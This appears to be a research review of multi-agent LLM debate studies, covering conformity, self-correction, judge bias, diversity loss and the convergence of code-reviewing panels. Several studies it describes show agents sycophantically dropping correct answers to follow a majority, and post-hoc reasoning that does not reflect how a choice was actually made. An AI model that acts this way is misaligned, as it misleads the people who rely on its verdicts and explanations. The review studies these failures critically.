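A prompt can make an agent change its answer without mentioning a peer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open-weight models by showing them a wrong answer attributed to no one. The models abandoned their correct answers in 66.5% of cases, compared with 10.3% when they were asked again with no answer shown. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the rate, but merely labelling its source as a person did not reliably do so. Much of the conformity reported in other experiments may therefore be a response to an answer appearing in the prompt. The models could still be treating that answer as information, since whoever wrote the prompt presumably had a reason to include it.

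Extra text can also change an answer regardless of its content. To control for this, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes a condition in which agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Hao and colleagues varied the text that accompanied one peer's wrong answer. The generic text in the table below described the answer as reasonable and consistent without discussing the question. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model chose the wrong answer.

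| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer with generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer with a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The plausible argument was the most effective message for all three models. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the peer's answer and DeepSeek less likely, which suggests that DeepSeek was better at noticing that the text contained no argument. The models adopted the peer's answer much more often than they would in an ordinary debate. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to harmful changes, and told each model that its earlier answer was correct. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had actually started with the same wrong answer that the peer now proposed.

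In real debate messages, too, the reasoning has more effect than the answer. Batra and colleagues measured how much each part of a peer's message changed the odds of the agent giving the peer's answer rather than its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the final-answer lines alone multiplied those odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning without those lines by about 3.7. Part of the reasoning's effect may still come from the answer, since an argument often makes its conclusion obvious.

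An agent also strongly favours its own earlier response. When researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own, the odds of the agent favouring that text rose by a factor of about 2 for Qwen, 3 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma, although the wording was identical. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference. Descriptions of the peer also had an effect, with a good track record carrying more weight than a professor's title. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description.

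Batra and colleagues tested when an agent's answer changes by making it choose an option after reading the prompt but before writing any reasoning. They compared this choice with the answer the agent gave when allowed to reason. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answers, the two matched in 65.4% of cases in debate and 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

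The researchers conclude that the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers often elaborates a choice it has already made. This is a good reason to distrust an agent's explanation of why it changed its answer, but its peers' arguments may still have influenced the choice, because a model processes an argument while reading it, before it writes anything. A peer's message also supplies a specific alternative, which an agent reflecting alone usually has to work out for itself, so the early choice should match the final answer more often in debate. The early choice was also not very firm. When the researchers gave Qwen some of its own reasoning about a different question before it chose, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to 4.6.

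### Stated agreement and the agent's own position

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studied this with 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups of two or three agents used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. After each turn, an agent reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and, separately, its current answer to the survey question.

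Before each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test every position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone. Across groups, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. But they rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. The last option an agent chose matched its initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

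An agent can criticise a peer's reasons and still share its conclusion. Many agents also probably chose the same option as their peers from the start and so had nothing to change, since they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received even with no instruction about tone.

To create real opposition, Qian privately told one agent in each mixed pair to argue against its partner's conclusion. The partner then changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. But the partner could see the challenger's initial answer, so where the two had agreed, the sudden opposition may have been unconvincing.

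Explicit concessions were more closely associated with changed answers. When a peer mildly disagreed with an agent and the agent then reported strong agreement with the criticism, the agent changed its answer every time in the GPT-5.6 groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, though there were only about twenty such cases in each type of group.

An agent can also become less committed to its answer without changing it. Qian asked the two open-weight models to rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7, once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. In exchanges where both sides reported mild disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's barely changed (6.97 and 6.84). The probability of the chosen option changed most when the agent first committed itself. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 45.9% with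 only the question in the prompt to 93.0% once the model's own answer was included.

### Reading a premise that nobody states

When people give in to a group, their later beliefs help distinguish informational from normative influence. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for similar evidence in a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. They first tried to read the agent's own answer from these while it stated a different one. In 1,000 test cases where a coordinator had told the agent which letter to report, their method never ranked the agent's own letter first.

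Ni and Zou then used questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to its capital. They call the intermediate entity, here Spain, the bridge, and it never appears in the conversation. The agent first answers correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again.

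The researchers decode the activations at the start of the second answer with a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at a given layer usually affect the model's output and ranks every token in the vocabulary accordingly. They measure how often the bridge is among the top 100 of at least 128,000 tokens, then subtract the rate for an entity from an unrelated question. A reading of 0.85 means that the bridge appeared in the top 100 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated entity.

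The table gives the readings for agents that gave in. In the "hidden" columns, the researchers had replaced the agent's initial answer with a note that it had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible (%) | Reading | Gave in, answer hidden (%) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
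| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

Agents often still represented the original bridge while stating the majority's answer. This happened in three of the four models when agents could see their earlier answers, and in all four when those answers were hidden. In three models, no agent switched to the majority's answer on the capital-city questions, so most of these results come from questions about birthplaces and universities. The size of the effect also depends on how many top tokens are counted. When only the top ten counted, the reading with earlier answers visible fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

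When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its initial answer, it gave in to a wrong majority on 89% of questions, up from 8%. This is consistent with the relabelling experiment, in which an agent's own text strongly influenced it. Hiding the initial answer had the opposite effect on Llama, so showing agents their earlier answers will not protect every model from a wrong majority.

### What the readings can show about belief

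A positive reading shows that the model was still computing the bridge, a premise of the correct answer, when it gave the wrong answer, but not that it believed the correct one. The readings with the initial answer hidden suggest that the question alone can produce the bridge. For example, a model may need to represent Spain to process a question about the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. An agent might also accept the majority's answer and keep the bridge. If a question asks for the birth country of someone born in Strasbourg, an agent that now places Strasbourg in Germany will still represent Strasbourg.

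Ni and Zou therefore strengthened the representation of the original bridge in agents that had given in, to test whether it could still lead to the original answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the original answer became the most likely continuation in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. These agents evidently still connected the bridge with the correct answer. The intervention did not work in Gemma or Llama, and they chose its strength after seeing the results.

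A reading near zero is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state something false, nearly all complied, and the reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. Nobody had given these agents a reason to change their minds. An agent that only has to repeat an answer may not work through the question, so a missing bridge does not mean that the agent has accepted the answer.

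Ni and Zou also ran unscripted debates among three copies of each model and used the same lens to find which candidate answer each agent's activations favored. After one revision, voting on the agents' stated answers was more accurate than voting on the internal ones in all four models. For Qwen3.6-27B the accuracies were 78% and 70%, and for the other models the gap was two to five points.

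## Degeneration of thought, and debate as its proposed cure

An agent that reconsiders an answer alone has no new information. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) called one result of this "degeneration of thought" in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Once a model is confident in an answer, it cannot produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even if the answer is wrong. They proposed debate as the cure at about the same time as Du and colleagues, but with a different procedure.

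One of their examples is a puzzle that asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the rolling circle's centre travels a path four times as long as that circle's circumference. Three seems right because it is the ratio of the two circumferences, and the model gave that answer. When it reflected, it judged that it had understood the problem and used the right formula, and answered three again.

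To see how common degeneration of thought was, Liang and colleagues had models reflect or debate for five rounds and judged by hand whether consecutive responses disagreed. Models that reflected rarely contradicted their previous response. The paper suggests three causes: biases learned from training text, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback. It bases these partly on writing about human reflection, and the experiments do not establish how much each contributes.

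### Two sides and a judge

In Du and colleagues' procedure, agents with identical instructions answer simultaneously and then vote. Liang and colleagues instead gave the agents opposing roles:

1. Both debaters receive the question and a note that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer.
2. The affirmative debater gives an answer and its reasons.
3. The negative debater, whose prompt states that it disagrees with the affirmative side, gives its own answer and reasons.
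4. A judge agent decides whether the debate has produced the correct solution. If so, the debate stops.
5. Otherwise the debaters continue, with the whole exchange in their prompts. After three rounds the judge has to extract an answer.

The main experiments used the same early version of GPT-3.5 as Du and colleagues, in all three roles. The researchers chose two tasks where the obvious answer is usually wrong. The first was translating 1,000 ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, and professional translators scored the translations from 1 to 5. The second was solving 200 arithmetic puzzles like the one about the circles.

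| Method | Ambiguous words | Ambiguous grammar, no context | Ambiguous grammar, with context | Puzzles correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.14 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5, reflection | 3.43 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 27.5 |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 3.78 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 3.41 | 3.63 | 3.65 | 51.0 |

With debate, GPT-3.5 translated better than GPT-4, though the lead was clear only for ambiguous words. For a Chinese military phrase that literally means "eat up an enemy division", GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with self-reflection both kept "eat up", while the debate ended with "eliminate". On the puzzles, debate also beat self-consistency, which scored 29.5%. However, the paper reports a temperature of 0 for its experiments. If that setting also applied to self-consistency, the samples would have been nearly identical, and voting could have improved little on a single answer.

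Longer and larger debates did not improve the translations. When the judge had to answer after a fixed number of rounds, an automatic measure of translation quality was highest after one round, and even that score was lower than when the judge could choose when to stop. Adding a third debater reduced the translators' average score from 3.69 to 3.58, and adding a fourth reduced it to 3.49. In the transcripts, the debaters seemed to lose track of one another's views as the text grew longer.

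Using the sentences with ambiguous words, Liang and colleagues also varied how much the prompt required debaters to disagree, from consensus on every point to disagreement on every point. Translations were best with a moderate amount of disagreement. When required to disagree on every point, debaters opposed each other 98.8% of the time, and the researchers suspect they were trying to win rather than to find the right translation.

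The judge may also be biased when the debaters are different models. In 400 debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's answer 256 times and GPT-3.5's 129 times, with 15 ties. The researchers concluded that a judge prefers its own model. But GPT-4 was also the better translator, so an impartial judge would probably have favored it too. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same debates would have helped separate the two explanations.

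### Self-correction without outside feedback

Degeneration of thought implies that a model reviewing its own work changes its answers too rarely. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that it could also change them too often (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023). They asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

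| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it did change an answer, the change was more often harmful than beneficial. On CommonsenseQA, where several options usually seem relevant, asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards another option. None of the three wordings of the request tested on GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy above that of its first answers.

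Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these to a procedure that used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model revised only its wrong answers, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Other gains came from a poor initial prompt. In one writing task, the request for a revision contained instructions that the first prompt had left out. When the researchers moved these into the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction reduced it to 75.1.

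The two papers agree that a model is bad at judging whether its own answer is correct, but they tested this where different mistakes were likely. If a model is right with probability *p*, then reconsidering raises its accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × rate of beneficial changes > *p* × rate of harmful changes

On Liang and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time, so reconsidering could help even if a correct answer were more than twice as likely to be changed as a wrong one was to be corrected. On GSM8K, where it was right 76% of the time, reconsidering would help only if a correct answer were less than a third as likely to be changed as a wrong one was to be corrected. Telling a second debater to oppose the first answer is therefore much more likely to help on questions chosen because the first answer is usually wrong. Liang and colleagues still found a gain on GSM8K, but it was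 3.6 points over a single agent that reasoned step by step, compared with 9 points on the puzzles.

### Isolated agents against debating agents

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna reported that isolated agents did better than debating ones, the reverse of Liang and colleagues' result. They used groups of ten copies of one small model, with no roles and no judge. Each agent answered, revised its answer twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, an agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, with a reminder that they might be wrong. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer.

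In the third condition, the control for extra text, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. That text could still affect their answers, since an agent might pick up a useful arithmetic method or be confused by its numbers. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

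| Task and model | One agent, first answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

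Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, and debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Neither Llama difference was statistically significant. Except for Qwen on GSM-Hard, each row comes from three runs of the same 100 questions, and some of the gaps are fragile. Qwen's debates on MMLU scored 63%, 65% and 54%, so one poor run accounts for much of the six-point deficit. At a higher temperature, debate slightly beat self-correction for Qwen on MMLU, 61.7% to 60.0%.

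The large gains from self-correction do not refute Huang and colleagues, because they come from comparing a vote of ten revised answers with one agent's first answer. The first prompt also limited agents to four lines, while the revision prompt did not. When the researchers gave a single Qwen agent more room and told it to check its work, it scored 66.7% on the MMLU questions, matching the ten self-correcting agents while using a tenth of the tokens.

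Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failures of debate to three mechanisms. The first is sycophantic conformity, where agents adopt the answer most common among their peers. They report rates of up to 85.5%, but this probably overstates the effect, because the measure in their appendices counts every agent that holds the most common answer, including those that already held it. The main figures appear to use the same count.

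The second, contextual fragility, is a loss of correct answers when peers' reasoning fills the prompt. In Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers in the last round, compared with 6.9% for Qwen and 10.9% for Llama. Ministral's agents agreed with one another less in debate than in isolation, so conformity does not explain the loss. Unrelated reasoning also left the model 17 points below self-correction, which suggests that much of the damage came from having other text in the prompt. In the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, an average of 4.8 of the ten agents had initially been right.

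The third mechanism, consensus collapse, occurs when the vote fails to select a correct answer that at least one agent gave. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent was right at the end of 53.0% of debates, but the vote was right in only 20.7%. This gap is poor evidence against debate in particular. On the MMLU questions, it was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models (41.7 points versus 24.3 for Llama). If ten agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right about 94% of the time, so any group whose answers remain scattered will show a large gap.

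### Whether the two results conflict

Both results could be true, because the studies used different controls. Liang and colleagues compared debate with one agent reflecting alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared it with a vote among ten isolated agents, which can remove individual mistakes without discussion. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o groups voted equally well after reflection and after a full exchange, which also suggests that debate adds less when the control includes a vote.

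The instructions also differed. A negative debater has to find something wrong with the first answer, and with only two debaters there is no majority to join. An agent that sees nine peers and has no instruction to oppose them can switch to the most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna doubt that requiring disagreement would have helped, since agents might then attack sound reasoning, but they did not test this.

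Difficulty alone does not explain the difference, because single agents did about as badly on GSM-Hard as GPT-3.5 did on the puzzles. The kind of mistake may matter more. An agent can catch a slip with large numbers on a second attempt, but it is likely to repeat a tempting misreading of the question until something makes it doubt that reading.

Model size is not an obvious explanation either, since Qwen2.5-32B also scored higher on GSM-Hard with self-correction (63.0%) than with debate (58.6%). But debate did better in some of the smaller experiments. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 90% after debate and 87% after self-correction. A mixed group of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50% with self-correction, though the same mixture did worse with debate on MMLU. A direct test would use one model,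 the same questions and the same number of responses, and vary only the instruction to disagree.

### When the aim is several different proposals

A user who asks for stories or research ideas may want several good but different proposals. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, tested how debate affects such a set. Five copies of a model each wrote a draft and revised it twice after reading the others' drafts, and a judge running the same model picked one final text. The researchers repeated this process 15 times per prompt and measured how much the final texts differed within groups of five.

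They used the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. A program converts each text into a vector that represents its meaning and computes the similarity of every pair. It divides this table of similarities by the number of texts and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1. Then

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Five identical texts score 1 and five completely dissimilar ones score 5. For two texts with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75. If the similarity is 0.9, the score falls to 1.22.

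In the control condition, the same judge picked the best of five independent drafts, so any difference must come from the discussion. Each cell below gives the control score, then the debate score. A larger model rated quality out of 100.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, quality | Qwen3-8B, diversity | Gemma-3-12B, quality | Gemma-3-12B, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | 67.2 → 74.0 | 2.58 → 2.47 | 76.3 → 82.5 | 2.66 → 2.44 |
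| Argumentative essays | 74.2 → 80.6 | 1.54 → 1.47 | 82.4 → 84.9 | 1.72 → 1.68 |
| Practical problems with household objects | 66.9 → 76.3 | 1.52 → 1.48 | 77.4 → 81.1 | 1.66 → 1.60 |
| Creative writing | 76.5 → 80.2 | 2.21 → 2.21 | 80.9 → 84.3 | 2.61 → 2.58 |

Debate improved quality in all eight comparisons and reduced diversity in seven. Most of the reductions were small, and several were no larger than the variation between groups of runs. The pattern is clearer in longer debates. From one round of revision to five, the quality of Qwen's research ideas rose from 69.9 to 78.0, while their diversity fell from 2.54 to 2.38. Combining five different models made the ideas much more varied, but debate still reduced their diversity from 3.41 to 3.29.

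In seven of the eight comparisons, a single agent that refined its own draft also produced more varied texts across runs than debate did. Liang and colleagues found that debate produces more diverse translations than reflection, but they compared the two sides' translations within one debate, where one side was told to disagree. Both findings can hold, because a debate can contain several ideas and still produce similar results each time it is run.

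A loss of diversity within each debate need not reduce diversity across debates, though Nguyen and colleagues claim to prove that it must. If the agents in each debate all copied one of their own drafts, chosen at random, every debate would end in complete agreement, but the final texts would vary across debates as much as independent drafts do. The observed loss of diversity may come from how the agents combined their drafts, since they were prompted to merge the best elements of one another's ideas.

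Their remedy gives each agent a different style of thinking and shows it only the two drafts least like its own. For Qwen's research ideas, diversity as measured by the Vendi Score rose to 3.04, but quality fell from 74.0 to 71.5. Some of the added variety was useless. When asked how to carry an antique lamp with a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, one group reflected on the lamp's value and never explained how to carry it. Such an answer can still raise the Vendi Score because it differs from the others.

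Someone who wants one polished text can accept a small loss of diversity, but the drawbacks of debate matter more to someone who wants a set of different proposals. Each debate in this study took 16 model calls and produced one text. The same number of calls could have produced 16 independent drafts, and a user could then have refined the most promising ones separately.

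## How a majority becomes unanimity when agents answer together

When all the agents revise at once, simple counting favors the majority. Suppose seven agents split four to three. Each member of the majority sees three peers who share its answer and three who don't, while each member of the minority sees two who agree with it and four who disagree. If every agent adopts the most common answer among its peers and keeps its own answer when there is a tie, the three dissenters switch and the group is unanimous after one exchange, whether or not the majority was right.

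### Near-unanimity after one round

Real debates can come close to this. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judge whether 600 short computer programs were correct. Other models had written the programs, and Shu established the right verdicts by running each program through a full set of tests. The judges first gave a verdict alone. In each of three further rounds, they saw their six peers' latest verdicts, unnamed and in random order, with up to 400 characters of each peer's reasoning.

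| | Alone | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels (%) | 39.5 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Four-to-three splits | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts changed since the previous round (%) | – | 11.78 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy of the panel's vote (%) | 91.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

The first round accounts for 93% of the rise in unanimity. The debate corrected two of the panel's 24 errors and added none, so accuracy barely changed. But by the end all 22 remaining errors were unanimous, up from 8 unanimous errors at the start.

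When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, they nearly always joined the majority of their peers (260 of 270 changes, excluding six by judges who saw a tie). One judge correctly found a bug but then dropped its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". The models differed greatly, with GLM-5-Turbo changing 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changing 26.1%.

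The table covers only 291 of the 600 programs. Shu permanently dropped a program once any judge's response contained no readable verdict, and this happened mostly on contested programs. Of the programs lost in the first round, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the 277 first-round losses. Leaving it out of the panel gave the same pattern but increased the sample to only 298 programs, so we still know little about how debate affects the hardest cases.

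In a smaller test on 141 mathematics problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of wrong consensuses from one to seven. By contrast, the committees that Qian gave opinion questions hardly changed. A peer's view on a question of values gives an agent less reason to change its own than a peer's verdict on a program, which is evidence about a fact. Many of Qian's agents also probably agreed from the start.

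### What the peers contributed

Shu also repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed. The table shows the percentage of panels that were unanimous, across the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

| Condition | Unanimous panels (%) |
|---|---|
| Initial verdicts | 43.2 |
| Random verdicts from invented peers, with stock reasons | 78.2 |
| A second look without peers | 83.6 |
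| Peers' real verdicts without their reasoning | 89.6 |
| Full debate | 93.9 |

Asking the judges to reconsider without seeing one another's verdicts produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Hao and colleagues had already found that agents change many answers when they reconsider alone, but here the changes also brought the judges closer to agreement. Shu's controls do not explain why. The second prompt may have made the judges slightly more willing to approve a program. About 82% of the initial verdicts were already "correct", so a general shift towards approval would have increased agreement by itself.

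The same drift towards leniency would complicate the result with random verdicts. When judges changed their minds, they moved towards the invented majority 89.5% of the time, but blind conformity may not explain all of these changes. Shu had set the random verdicts to "correct" 82% of the time, to match the real ones, so a judge that was only becoming more lenient would usually have appeared to follow its peers.

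Showing the judges their peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts raised unanimity by 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), though part of this increase may be due to longer prompts. Most of the agreement therefore formed without persuasion, but the judges saw only 400-character excerpts of the reasoning, which gave them little chance to persuade one another.

### A check that comes too late

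An independent check can sometimes correct a panel's mistake. Shu's check ran each program on a fixed fifth of its tests, and the result replaced one judge's vote. Changing one vote out of seven can reverse the verdict only if the panel is split four to three. Shu replaced each of the seven judges in turn on all 291 programs, making 2,037 substitutions before the debate and again after each of its three rounds. Before the debate, eight substitutions reversed the panel's verdict, all correctly. After each round, none did.

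The check was not very powerful before the debate either. The eight reversals came from two programs, each of which could be corrected by replacing any of the four judges in its majority. The more important loss is that close votes can no longer be used to identify doubtful cases. Across all 600 programs, the initial vote was right on 65.3% of the four-to-three splits and 85.5% of the rest. A system could have sent the close cases for more testing, but no close votes remained after two rounds of debate.

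Shu makes the broader claim that dissent flagged two-thirds of the panel's initial errors on the 291 programs, but about 60% of all initial verdicts had at least one dissenter. By these figures, the panel was initially wrong on 9% of the programs where its members disagreed and 7% of those where they were unanimous. Dissent was therefore a useful warning only when the vote was close.

If the check can overrule the panel outright, it can act even when the vote isn't close, but it can also be wrong. When Shu allowed this after debate, the check made three changes, and only one was correct. Before debate, when it could overrule only close votes, every change it made was correct. Such a check is best run on the initial answers, before the agents have reconsidered them even on their own.

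### Getting out of a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, followed individual agents through debates about logic puzzles. The agents had to work out each character's role from statements the characters made about one another. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Three agents each assigned all the roles alone, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

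Wu and colleagues recorded each agent's position before and after every discussion. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the correct role more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended with the correct role 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The 3.6% is the share of discussions in which one model, in a team with GPT-5 nano and Qwen-Turbo, began with the same wrong answer as the majority and finished with the right one. It does not measure how often the group recovered, or how often a correct dissenter held out, since the model was itself part of the wrong majority.

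Wu and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that weaker agents defer to the group. However, a majority of three agents can include all three, so some of these discussions probably had no correct peer to learn from. A weak model may also stay wrong because it cannot solve the puzzle, and the study had no control in which the agent reconsidered alone.

The groups' votes were much more accurate after debate, rising from 17.3% to 69.3% of puzzles solved with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Before debate, the average agent had solved more of the four-character puzzles (35.3%) than the vote had, so correct agents must often have been in the minority. Either they later persuaded their peers or the peers found the solution on further attempts, and herding toward the majority could not have produced either result alone. GPT-5 settled any ties in the final vote, but this cannot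 account for the whole improvement, because the agents' individual accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose, to 77.1%.

A correct solution to such a puzzle is easy to check against the characters' statements, which may help a minority that has found it. To test whether good arguments made the difference, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate each agent's reasons. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended correct more than 90% of the time. But the rating prompt included the puzzle's solution, so the link between high ratings and correct answers is unsurprising.

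### When a correct majority loses

Herding doesn't change the group's vote, so if the vote becomes less accurate, some correct majorities must have broken up. Wynn and colleagues compared the vote's accuracy before debate and after two revisions, and found that it fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. They tested ten groups of three agents, each a different combination drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on five random samples of 100 questions from each of three tasks. All ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o-mini was the strongest on every task and Mistral the weakest.

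| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

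Wynn and colleagues emphasize that debate can do harm even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. The evidence comes mainly from groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost seven or eight points on each task. Groups of three Llama agents lost about half as much without any weaker partner, so the Mistral agent can hardly account for the entire decline. Groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the reported uncertainty.

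Across all revisions, harmful changes outnumbered beneficial ones. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it, and less likely with each peer who did. Telling the agents they would earn a payoff for every correct answer did not help, and in many cases it increased the number of harmful changes.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a correct majority changed its answer. Seven agents had to judge the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly called it false, with stated confidence between 0.59 and 0.63. The other three were slightly less confident, at 0.55 to 0.58, and suggested that a frightened spider might head for the nearest cover, which could be near a person. After three rounds, all seven called the claim true, with confidence between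 0.71 and 0.80. No new evidence had come in, and one agent cited the network's agreement as its reason.

In this study, the agents' own responses were not the only influence on their verdicts. After each round, a program calculated a score for every agent from its verdict and those of the agents it was connected to:

score = [α·p·y + (1 − α)·Σ pⱼyⱼ] ÷ [α·p + (1 − α)·Σ pⱼ]

Here *y* is 1 if the agent calls the claim false and 0 if it calls it true, *p* is its stated confidence, and the sums run over its neighbours. The parameter α sets the weight of the agent's own verdict. A score of at least 0.5 makes the new verdict "false". With the opening votes on the spider claim, the formula would not have changed the verdict of any of the four correct agents, whatever the value of α. Before counting its own verdict, the most confident of them had three correct neighbours with a combined confidence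 of 1.80 and three wrong ones with 1.70. The reversal must therefore have started with what the models wrote after reading one another.

Han and colleagues ran the same procedure on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated, and varied how many neighbours each agent could read. With GPT-4o and α at 0.75, increasing the number of neighbours from two to six cut the time to consensus from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. Accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, but this gain is uncertain because the standard errors were as high as nine points. The researchers warn that dense networks also produce more high-confidence errors, as in the spider case. Even so, the average results don't suggest that agents would judge better if they read fewer peers.

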